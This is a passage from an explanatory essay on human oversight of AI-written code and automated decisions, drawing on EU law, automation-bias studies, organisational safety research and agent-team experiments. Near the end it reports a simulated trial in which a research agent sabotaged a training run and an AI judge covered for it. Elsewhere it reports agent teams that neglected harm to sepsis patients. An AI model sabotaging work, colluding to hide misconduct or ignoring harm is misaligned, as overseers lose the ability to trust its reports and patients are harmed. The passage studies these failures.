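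The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a person who merely confirms what the software has decided, but courts can discount that person's role. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in deactivating some drivers' accounts.

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, companies that develop high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer should be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An amendment has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and managing workers, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

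Software that repairs a shop's tax calculation would probably not count as high-risk, but software that assigns work to the shop's engineers based on their behaviour or personal traits could.

Article 14 also expects overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may be a weak safeguard, because Skitka's students knew the aid could be wrong and knew which instruments to trust instead.

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers the approximately 43 million people in the EU who find work through apps. It gives them rights to information about automated systems, to human review of significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms must employ enough competent people to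 oversee their systems and give them authority to override automated decisions. Platforms must also protect these overseers from dismissal for using that authority, since people who fear for their jobs may hesitate to overrule the software.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and only four of the 27 met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). Three of them were Italy, Slovakia and Estonia, and about half of the other 24 countries were still debating legislation the day before the deadline (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). The fourth appears to be Lithuania, based on a Hungarian news report (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). In the remaining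 countries, workers generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private platform until their parliament acts, although the GDPR already applies.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that such rules can make matters worse. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies on how governments use algorithms, for example to advise judges or decide who receives benefits. His argument has three steps:

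1. The policies let an agency use a risky algorithm as long as a person oversees it.
2. Experiments show that people can't reliably do what the policies require. They accept bad advice, and they also override good advice.
3. Oversight therefore fails to correct the algorithm's flaws, but it makes the algorithm look safe enough to adopt, and lets the agency and the supplier pass responsibility to the overseer.

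Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to explain why an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and to present evidence that people can oversee the algorithm in the way the agency proposes. The public or its representatives would then review the explanation and evidence.

The experiments on automation bias support his second step for people who monitor a stream of decisions. They are weaker evidence about people who review a single decision after a complaint. A driver who contests the loss of his account may be able to show that a passenger confused him with somebody else, which the algorithm had no way to detect. The reviewer has one case, a reason to doubt the software and time to investigate, and she doesn't have to stay alert through thousands of correct decisions. Such reviews can still become a formality, as the Uber case shows, and they don't help drivers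 who don't complain.

Green's third step depends on what would happen without the oversight rule. A token overseer does harm if the agency would otherwise have abandoned the algorithm, because the overseer's presence makes the algorithm acceptable. But if the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, even a poor overseer may catch some errors.

### Making oversight work

Supporters of human oversight can reply that many of these failures come from poor working conditions, which employers can change. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, divides the causes of automation bias among users, technical design and organisations. An employer who only tells the overseer to pay attention does not address the technical or organisational causes.

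Training can help if it lets people see the machine fail. Jennifer Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. A study by Skitka, Mosier and two colleagues found that teaching people about automation bias reduced commission errors (following wrong instructions from the machine) but not omission errors (missing problems it didn't report). Working in pairs didn't help. An overseer who knows about the bias may therefore still miss problems that the machine doesn't report.

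Better displays can make checking quicker. Bainbridge recommended showing operators the target values next to the actual ones, and having the computer make its decisions by methods and at a pace that a person can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. The shop's engineer might receive small changes, each with a list of the orders whose tax would differ and by how much. She could then spot a wrong total without reading any code. OpenAI's team, by contrast, organised its code primarily for agents to read.

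The strongest evidence that people and AI can check work well together comes from breast cancer screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which included more than 100,000 women, an AI system scored each X-ray for risk. One radiologist read the lower-risk images, two read the highest-risk ones, and the system marked suspicious areas for them. This arrangement found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with 44% fewer readings, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read everything as usual. Claude Code's risk classifier directs human attention in a similar way, but in Sweden at least one person looked at every image. The radiologists also kept practising. The trial didn't test how well they would read without the AI after years of using it.

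An employer can also test how well its own overseers catch faults. Some airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage to see whether screeners notice them. The shop could plant known faults in a few of the changes it sends to its engineer, and remove the faults before release. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators stop trusting it, so the shop would have to tell the engineer afterwards which faults were planted. If she catches 18 out of 20, the shop has some of the evidence Green asks for. If she catches five, it would do better to give her fewer changes and more time, or stop presenting her approval as a safeguard.

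## What organisational safety research says about removing human checks

Even when an engineer can catch 18 of 20 planted faults, her company decides how many changes she sees, who listens to her objections and whether she can stop a release. Since the 1970s, sociologists, psychologists and engineers have studied how organisations that run nuclear plants, ships and spacecraft handle these matters, and why their arrangements sometimes fail. They disagree about whether adding a layer of checking usually makes an organisation safer. Most of them wrote long before AI agents existed, so applying their theories to AI review takes some inference.

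### Complexity and speed

In 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room went out because the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. Other readings suggested that the reactor held too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

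Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, built a theory on this accident and others in chemical plants, aircraft and ships. In a 1984 book he argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems with both complex interaction and tight coupling. Complex interaction means that parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. Tight coupling means that one event quickly leads to the next, with little time or slack to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a muddle over timetables rarely turns into a disaster. A nuclear plant is complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow called its accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system works, even if they are rare.

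In Perrow's terms, a human reviewer's slowness is slack. If the online shop's agents write, approve and release a change within ten minutes, a wrong tax rule can reach the invoices, refunds and accounts before anyone looks at it. More AI reviewers wouldn't restore the slack, and they would add more interacting parts. In the refund code, for example, each round of AI review may have created the bugs that the next round found. Perrow's theory supports loosening the coupling instead, as Claude Code's staged releases and off switches do.

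The theory is hard to test because there is no agreed way to measure either property. After an accident, an analyst can nearly always find some complexity to blame. An online shop is also very different from a reactor, although it becomes more like one each time its agents connect another service.

### Organisations that rarely fail

At Berkeley in the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied US air traffic control, a Californian utility with a nuclear plant, and the Navy's aircraft carriers, all of which did dangerous work with very few accidents. On a carrier, even the most junior sailor can halt flight operations. When a seaman on the *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where an engine could have sucked it in, the crew sent the planes already in the air to land bases until the tool was found. The next day his commanders praised him at a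 ceremony.

Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later summarised the habits of such "high-reliability organisations" in five principles, two of which apply directly to review. Reluctance to simplify means that people don't rush to treat an odd event as a familiar one. Deference to expertise means that in a crisis, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever their rank.

On this view, a company that removes its human readers has to say who will now notice weak signals and who may stop the work. A human reader can raise a concern about a change before she can name a fault. In Claude Code's process, agents vote on each possible bug and drop the ones most of them reject. That spares people many false alarms, but a rejected finding could also be the first sign of a new problem. Deference to expertise also requires someone with expertise, and an engineer who has only approved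 changes for years may have lost it.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies this research to AI, points out that high-reliability organisations spread responsibility for safety widely but make clear who is accountable for each decision. It also warns against treating a safety culture as a component that a company can install.

The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records and described their habits, which is a weakness because less reliable organisations may have had many of the same habits. Aircraft carriers also train constantly, and no competitor gets ahead when they stop to look for a lost tool.

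### How defences wear away

James Reason, a British psychologist, compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are mistakes by the people doing the work, and others, which he called latent conditions, are decisions by designers and managers that may do no harm for years.

One of his cases was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. The captain couldn't see them from the bridge, and managers had turned down earlier requests from captains for a warning light. Under the company's orders, the captain assumed the ship was ready unless somebody told him otherwise. A team that merges a change after an hour if nobody objects is also treating silence as confirmation.

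In Reason's Swiss cheese model, removing one check makes the weaknesses in the others matter more. If tests, an AI reviewer and a person each independently miss a tenth of faults, one fault in 1,000 reaches customers. Without the person, one in 100 does. Adding a second AI reviewer would restore the number of checks, but it may miss many of the same faults as the first.

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen argued in 1997 that disasters such as Zeebrugge, Bhopal and Chernobyl had little to do with chance. He thought competition pushes whole organisations towards danger. Managers look for cheaper ways to work and staff look for easier ones. Both move the organisation towards the limit of safe operation, which is hard to see until someone crosses it. Having several layers of defence can speed this up, because skipping one has no visible effect as long as the others hold.

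A company might therefore stop reading code because the tests are good, and later trim the tests because the AI reviewer is good. Some companies have already loosened their rules in steps. Meta raised its risk limit for automated code approval, and Assembled relaxed its policy and then audited less often. These steps may have been sensible, since both companies looked at results first. Rasmussen's model doesn't distinguish sensible steps from drift, so someone has to measure how close the company is to the limit of safe operation, for instance with planted faults.

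### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was eroding the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters. But each shuttle came back, and NASA gradually came to treat the erosion as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. It didn't require anyone to break a rule or knowingly gamble with lives. On the night before the launch, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer argued against it because of the cold forecast. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes how the burden of proof had by then reversed, so that people who urged caution had to prove that the launch was unsafe. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts.

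The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, but this was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. If the chance of disaster on each flight is *q*, the chance of 24 safe flights is (1 − *q*)²⁴, which stays above 5% until *q* reaches about 12%. So those 24 flights couldn't rule out a risk of one in nine. By the same reasoning, a team that has released 300 unread changes without a serious failure can rule out a failure rate above 1%, but not rates much below that. At 17,000 changes a day, a rate of 0.1% would still mean 17 serious failures a day.

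Barkett and colleagues think AI companies are drifting in a similar way. They name four mechanisms:

- Production pressure makes safety work look like delay.
- The absence of a disaster passes for evidence of safety.
- The division of labour keeps warnings from the people who could act on them.
- Outside overseers lose their independence, or never had any.

They recommend requiring separate evidence of safety for each new generation of AI systems, whatever the record of the previous one. A company that lets AI approve code would then have to repeat its audits whenever it changes the model that writes or reviews the code.

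They also concede that they have no proof of drift, because a company that relaxes its safety policy may instead have learned that the old policy was too strict. They suggest checking whether the change followed new safety information, which would point to learning, or competitors' actions, which would point to drift. The same test would work for code review if companies recorded why they removed each human approval.

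### When another check does harm

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, examined near-accidents with American nuclear weapons and concluded in 1993 that they fitted Perrow's theory better than the high-reliability view. He later described three ways that adding a backup can make a system less safe.

First, a backup may cause a failure or fail along with the system it backs up. In 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor near Detroit for safety came loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the fuel melted. Second, people may put in less effort because they expect somebody else to catch the problem. Third, an organisation that feels safer may take more risks. For example, a team with a new AI reviewer may merge larger changes more quickly.

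When two reviewers have similar blind spots, a small loss of effort by each can make the pair worse than one reviewer working alone. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of faults when she works alone, and that she and a colleague both relax when they share the job. If their errors are independent, the pair still does better than she did alone as long as each misses fewer than 32% of faults, because 0.32² is about 0.10. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that limit falls to 17% under the joint-miss formula.

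Perrow and Sagan would therefore doubt that a fourth AI reviewer makes the shop safer, and might prefer a simpler product or slower releases. High-reliability researchers are more favourable to overlapping checks, if people take them seriously and can act on them. The two sides also disagree about who should decide. Perrow argued that tight coupling calls for strict central control while complexity calls for local judgement, and that no organisation can have both. The Berkeley group replied that aircraft carriers do have both, because their crews follow the hierarchy in routine work and defer to expertise when something goes wrong.

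The value of an extra layer depends largely on what it does. A fourth agent that reads the same lines as the other three adds more comments to resolve and probably has similar blind spots. A switch that restores yesterday's version of the shop gives people time and lets an uneasy engineer act before she has proved that anything is wrong. Both sides in the dispute could support the switch.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

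The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve every new airliner, but for more than 50 years it has relied on manufacturers' staff to do part of the checking. Under a system the FAA set up in 2005, Boeing appoints and manages "authorised representatives", employees who check designs on the FAA's behalf. By the time of the 737 MAX, there were about 1,500 of them. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, or one engineer for about every 60 representatives.

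The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered it on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots countered the software more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea. On 10 March 2019, the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

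The fullest account of the approval process is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after reviewing an estimated 600,000 pages of records. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before approval, it had delegated 79 of 91. These included safety documents about MCAS, which the FAA had at first kept for itself.

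As a result, people at Boeing knew things about MCAS that the FAA's reviewers did not:

| | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot took over 10 seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic" | No evidence that any of the four representatives who knew passed it on |
| 2013 | Staff planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid extra certification and training | No evidence that the representative who agreed to the plan reported it |
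| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed | Officials agreed hours later to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, unaware of the redesign |
| 2016 | A representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data | The representative did not pass the concerns on |

Staying silent did not always break a rule. Boeing, for example, had no duty to report the simulator result, although federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The representatives also had reason to be careful about speaking up. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of respondents said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

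The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Vaughan found something similar at NASA, where people also followed the procedures.

The FAA's specific failure was to delegate work on a new and dangerous function under a system meant for familiar, low-risk designs, rather than to delegate too much overall. Boeing had helped make the function look familiar by describing it as part of something older. The share delegated, 79 out of 91, was not unusual. Four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018, and US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018.

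Meta's risk questionnaires have the same weakness, and a classifier that sorts code changes by risk could have it too. If the classifier relies on the author's description of a change, an honest but bland description could let a dangerous change skip human approval.

Audits after approval may not correct such a mistake in time. In February 2017, three unions representing FAA staff warned against moving engineers from early review to later audits, because the audits were unlikely to find unsafe features and passengers would be flying on the aircraft in the meantime. The reorganisation took effect only after the MAX was approved, so it didn't cause the crashes, but the unions' argument applies to any company that waits until after release to review a sample of changes.

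### Who answered for the MAX

Many bodies demanded explanations. The House committee held five hearings and interviewed two dozen people. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations, although two remain open. But staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced tests of pilots' reaction times during the MAX's recertification, and that senior FAA officials may have obstructed the inspector general's review.

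The consequences fell mainly on the company. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, under a deal to avoid prosecution for defrauding the FAA. Prosecutors charged only one employee, Mark Forkner, the former chief technical pilot for the 737, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Investigators could explain in great detail what had happened, but no court held any individual responsible. This was a "problem of many hands" even though people had made every decision.

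### Where the comparison with AI fails

An approved airliner carries passengers for decades, while a software company can often withdraw a faulty change within minutes. The company can therefore accept some mistakes that the FAA can't.

The FAA was also an outside regulator, which most software doesn't have. An AI reviewer at the shop is more like Boeing's representatives than the FAA, because the company that wants the release also controls the reviewer. Unlike those representatives, it has no salary to lose and doesn't fear its manager, and the company can check its logged messages for what it reported.

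The AI case is harder in another way. At Boeing, somebody nearly always knew about the problem. A pilot had measured the delay and a representative had asked about the sensor, so investigators could find and question them. If agents wrote and approved the shop's tax software, there may be no such person. Barkett and colleagues add that an engineer can inspect a rubber seal and measure its erosion, but it is often unclear whether an AI system's odd behaviour is a warning or normal.

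Case studies of disasters are also weak evidence of how often removing a check leads to one. Many companies have presumably dropped a review step without harm, but there are no public inquiries into those cases. Researchers can rerun a team of AI agents several hundred times under different rules, which they can't do with the *Challenger* launch.

### Diffusion of responsibility in AI teams

*AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, by Shen, Zhu and colleagues, found that teams of agents behaved less safely than a single agent based on the same model. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why. They used five Claude models and ran each arrangement of agents about 30 times per model. In the basic team, one agent acted as project manager and split the job into eight parts, and eight other agents each wrote the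 code for one part.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions set two goals: catch at least 95% of cases, and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The goals conflict. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating just 27 of those costs

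(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient.

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. Teams favoured saving money much more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for the other two.

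A second task was to recommend news articles, and the most popular ones were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a company can't assume that a better model will make a safer team, or that a team that is safe on one task will be safe on the next.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the term psychologists use when bystanders don't help because others are present. Agents in teams tested the finished program on real data less often than single agents did. When they saw that it was missing sick patients, they were less likely to fix it, and some ignored the problem or left it to another agent. On the sepsis task, the single agent's average advantage fell from 24 points to 4 once the analysis controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and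 tried to fix it. These behaviours account for 84% of the gap on that task. On the news task they account for only 16%, which is not statistically significant.

The explanation is therefore much stronger for the sepsis task than for the other. Even for sepsis, it doesn't prove causation, because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them. An AI model labelled the transcripts with access to each run's outcome, although it had to quote evidence for every label.

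Sagan's guards shirk to save themselves effort, but the agents seem to have been keeping to the parts they were assigned. Companies often want this, since an agent assigned to fix gift cards shouldn't rewrite the payroll. But it means nobody looks after the whole system unless someone is assigned to do so.

The researchers then tried to make the teams safer. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close it either. The table shows how many percentage points other arrangements added to the basic team's safety score, averaged over the five models.

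| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| One agent named as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Written safety specification from the manager | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| A single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Combining the lead with the specification worked best. The lead was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file, whoever had written it, while the specification seems to have made every agent more cautious. In a further test with ten consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the ethics scores of Opus 4.1 teams above the single agent's, as judged by another Claude model.

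The extra reviewers failed, which fits Sagan's doubts. The safety lead helped, which fits the high-reliability view that someone must be able to act. But all the agents were Claude models, and their tasks forced them to choose between safety and money. A missing line in the shop's tax code involves no such choice, so a safety lead might help less there.

Giving someone the title may not be enough either. When the agents had to report safety concerns to the project manager, who could read the files but not edit them, the gap remained. Boeing's representatives also had a formal role in safety, but 24 FAA engineers could hardly hear from 1,500 of them. Rules for AI companies are beginning to address this problem. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains a code that requires developers of general-purpose AI to say who owns, oversees,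 monitors and provides assurance on each serious risk, and to give these people money, staff and access to information.

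## Whether anyone can answer for a system nobody understands

A company can put someone in charge of a risk and give her staff and money, but she may still be unable to explain what its software did. The team behind Claude Code, whose process lets some changes through without human approval, wrote in October 2026 that nobody keeps a complete mental model of how the code works. *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head*, by the anonymous commentator claudenews (2026), quotes the team as saying "we don't think anyone needs to".

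InfoQ's headline omits the word "complete", which makes the claim sound more reckless than it is. Hardly anyone fully understood a large product before AI either, and the commentator accepts that many teams get by with partial understanding. The objection is that the team seems to rely on Claude, which also wrote most of the product, to explain whichever part a person asks about. It is unclear how anyone would notice if Claude gave a confident but wrong explanation.

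### What people understand of AI-written code

Programmers call the problem comprehension debt, a term that thenote.app's *Comprehension debt* traces to Jason Gorman in 2025. Osmani (2026), in *Comprehension Debt*, defines it as the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it any person understands. People notice technical debt, the future cost of shortcuts in the code, because everything gets slower and harder to change, but comprehension debt can grow while the code looks tidy and every test passes. Osmani retells a case from the computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey, in which a student team found in week seven that it couldn't make simple changes without breaking something else, and nobody on the team could explain why they had made certain design decisions. Storey (2026), in *Cognitive Debt Revisited*, adds that developers lose confidence, take longer to find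 faults and struggle to train newcomers.

Osmani's definition counts every line that nobody understands, even those nobody will ever need to change. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) describes the debt as the gap between what a team knows and what it must know to maintain its code. That description fits the online shop better, since its team can safely forget how an old Christmas banner works but not how the code calculates tax.

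Osmani thinks teams usually take on this debt without deciding to. But *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) found teams that did so knowingly, accepting working code before they could explain it or change it safely. Some then had AI repair the code too. One developer said, "people cannot understand the code, so we let AI inspect it". His team relied on regression tests, which check that whatever used to work still does.

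LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and leaders in the US and Europe (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. 58% said they understood what the changes were meant to do but not every detail, and 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Although 82% said developers still reviewed most or all AI-generated code by hand, only 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the rest of the system.

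CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies think human reviewers can't cope. The respondents also rated their own understanding, and those who were fairly confident fall outside the 26%. The figures also don't show how well reviewers understood code before AI. Bacchelli and Bird found in 2013 that Microsoft's reviewers already wrote many of their comments to work out what a colleague's change did.

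### Four kinds of understanding

People in this dispute often mean different things by "understanding". At least four are worth separating:

| Kind | What the person can explain | In the gift-card repair |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the software is for, and what would count as a fault | Customers should pay tax once |
| Design | How the parts fit together, and why | Refunds use the same tax rules as the checkout |
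| Detail | What particular lines do | Which line adds the tax a second time |
| Investigation | How to find out the rest when needed | How to replay an order and see where the total goes wrong |

Most of the LeadDev respondents seem to understand what the code is for but not how it works in detail. Few of the Claude Code team's critics demand that anyone understand the details. Osmani wrote in March that somebody must keep a mental model of the whole system, though not of every line. He later co-wrote the Claude Code post, which is compatible with that view if the team still understands the system's design.

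In *Comprehension Debt Is Refinanceable*, Phoenix (2026) thinks investigation can replace most of the rest. He agrees that AI widens the gap, but thinks the debt hardly matters if people can get a new explanation with almost no effort whenever they need one. If an agent can explain any part of the shop's code within a minute, people seem to have little reason to remember it.

How well someone must understand a system to answer for it depends on who is asking. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, argue that adequate understanding depends on the person, the thing to be understood and the purpose. A customer who was overcharged wants to know why and when she will get her money back, while the tax authority wants to know which orders were wrong and for how long. Neither expects the team lead to know the code from memory, and both would normally accept "I'll find out".

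He therefore doesn't need to know the details in advance, but he needs to know the system's purpose, to recognise the double charge as a fault, and enough of its design to realise that refunds may be wrong too. He also needs a way to find out the rest while the answer can still help someone.

Phoenix's proposal works better for questions about causes than for questions about reasons. Someone who asks "Why did the shop charge tax twice?" may want to know what caused the double charge, and the code still contains that answer. They may also want to know why anyone thought this was the right way to do it. An engineer might remember that she misread a tax notice, but an agent in a new session has no memory of writing the code. Unless the company kept the earlier session's log, the agent can only infer a plausible reason from the code, and the actual reason may be lost.

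Explanations also need checking. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that agents produce explanations that are useful, misleading or both. An explanation from the model that wrote the code may also repeat that model's mistake. paddo searched his logs for changes that Claude had reviewed and another company's model had then reviewed again. In 29 of 51 cases, the second model found a serious bug, including one that let a user read another user's files. These numbers are rough because Claude itself decided which findings were real, some of the code had changed between the two reviews, and one large pull request supplied 12 of the 29 cases.

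Answerability also includes responding to objections, according to *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026). Suppose the team lead reads out an agent's explanation, and the director asks why Irish customers paid the right amount if that was the cause. He can answer her if he can rerun an Irish order and see what happens, but not if he can only relay her question to the agent and read out its reply.

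### Whether anything new has happened

Many experienced engineers would say that none of this is new. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Large systems have exceeded any one person's understanding for decades.
2. Executives have always answered for work they couldn't follow. The head of an airline can't explain its engine software.
3. Accountability therefore doesn't require the person who answers to understand the system.
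4. So software written by AI agents poses no new problem.

The first three steps are right, but the fourth doesn't follow, because the head of the airline can send for someone who understands the engine software. Zhu and colleagues describe collective understanding as a capacity that a group has when its members know different things, can find and combine what they know, and can keep doing so as people leave. No single member has to understand everything, but a store of correct answers isn't enough without people who can use it. The investigators of the 737 MAX crashes had such people to question, but the shop's director may not if agents did all the work on the shop's tax code.

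Older systems were not always so well understood, though. *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI* (2026) mentions the 60-year-old COBOL code in banking systems, much of it written by people who must have retired or died. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in 1985 that programmers have a theory of their program that documents can't fully pass on. In his view, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if computers still run it. By that standard, some banks have relied on dead programs for years, and their executives have been in much the same position as the shop's director.

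However, few people would consider that code worth imitating, and the article cites it as an example of technical debt. Somebody also understood the code when the banks began to rely on it, and that knowledge took decades to disappear, whereas agents can leave a company dependent on code that nobody understands within an afternoon.

Marty Lamb, in Martian Software's *AI-Written Code Is Still Your Code. Are You OK With That?*, observes that people used to have to understand code, for the most part, in order to write it, so nobody counted the effort of understanding it separately. Colleagues also learned how the system fitted together by reading each other's changes, which Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, calls a happy accident that came from reading being faster than writing. In TechRadar's *The rise of “comprehension debt” in the age of AI coding*, the chief technology officer of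 Stack Overflow writes that developers can now, for the first time, produce large amounts of working software without fully understanding it. Programmers had already been copying code they didn't understand from Stack Overflow, but usually only a few lines at a time.

A better defence is that the director can ask the agent to explain the system. The agent can read all the code, answer questions at any hour, and will never retire. It may well be better at explaining why the system did something than an engineer who wrote the code two years ago and has forgotten it.

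An AI reviewer could still give an unreliable account. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes simulated trials by Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed. An AI judge reviewed the record and declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection. Human colleagues also cover for each other, but they risk losing their jobs if someone finds out.

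So the argument that nothing has changed holds for the executive, who never needed to understand the system personally. But it holds for the company as a whole only if the company keeps people who can investigate the system without relying on the agent's account.

### Blame without control or knowledge

Someone who can't explain a failure may still be to blame for it. Philosophers since Aristotle have usually set two conditions for blame. The control condition is that the person's action or inaction affected the outcome, and she could have acted otherwise. The knowledge condition is that she knew what might happen, or should have known. People's feelings seem to follow these conditions, though someone who feels blameless can be wrong. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight that involved a drone crash, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable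 and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash.

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody may meet the conditions for responsibility when a learning machine causes harm. A manufacturer normally answers for a defective product because it controls how the product works. But a learning machine may act in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could foresee, so for some harms nobody had enough control to deserve the blame. Matthias concluded that society must either ban such machines or accept a responsibility gap, according to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026).

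Matthias is right about particular actions. Nobody at the shop foresaw that an agent would charge tax twice on gift cards. But anyone who releases hundreds of unread changes can foresee that some will be wrong and that a few of those will affect what customers pay. Similarly, a haulage company that neglects its lorries' brakes knows that crashes become more likely, even if it can't predict which lorry will crash. People at the shop may therefore be to blame for running the process badly, even if nobody is to blame for the tax error.

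If the people in charge ran the process well, with good tests and quick refunds, perhaps nobody deserves blame. This gap existed before AI: a medicine can harm a patient after careful trials, and people call it an accident. Customers can still recover their money, because some forms of liability don't depend on fault.

Another difficulty is that when several people are each slightly at fault, each can blame the others. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this "problem of many hands" in government in 1980, and Bovens later took it up. Thompson preferred to judge each official individually, instead of blaming whoever is at the top or spreading the blame over everyone. For him, an official's responsibility depends on whether she helped to cause the harm and whether she acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance excuses her only if it wasn't her own fault.

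AI agents add steps at which there is no person to judge. *Accountable partial understanding* describes how a single change may start with a human request, pass through a model, an editing assistant, automatic tests and an approval, and then be released automatically. LeadDev asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Kerner reports that 48% of respondents named the person who requested the change and 14% named the person who approved it, so more than a third named neither.

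It is sensible to ask the person who requested the change first, though she may be a product manager who wrote "please fix the tax on gift cards" and never saw the code. By Thompson's tests, she helped to cause the fault but was probably not to blame for being unaware of it.

### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a moral crumple zone, in which a person absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the automated system and the company behind it.

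One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. A co-pilot pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The stall warning sounded, but it stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computer rejected the readings. When he lowered the nose, the warning came back. The plane hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. Many accounts blamed the pilots. Elish pointed out that because of automation, pilots had little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, yet they had to take over in an emergency.

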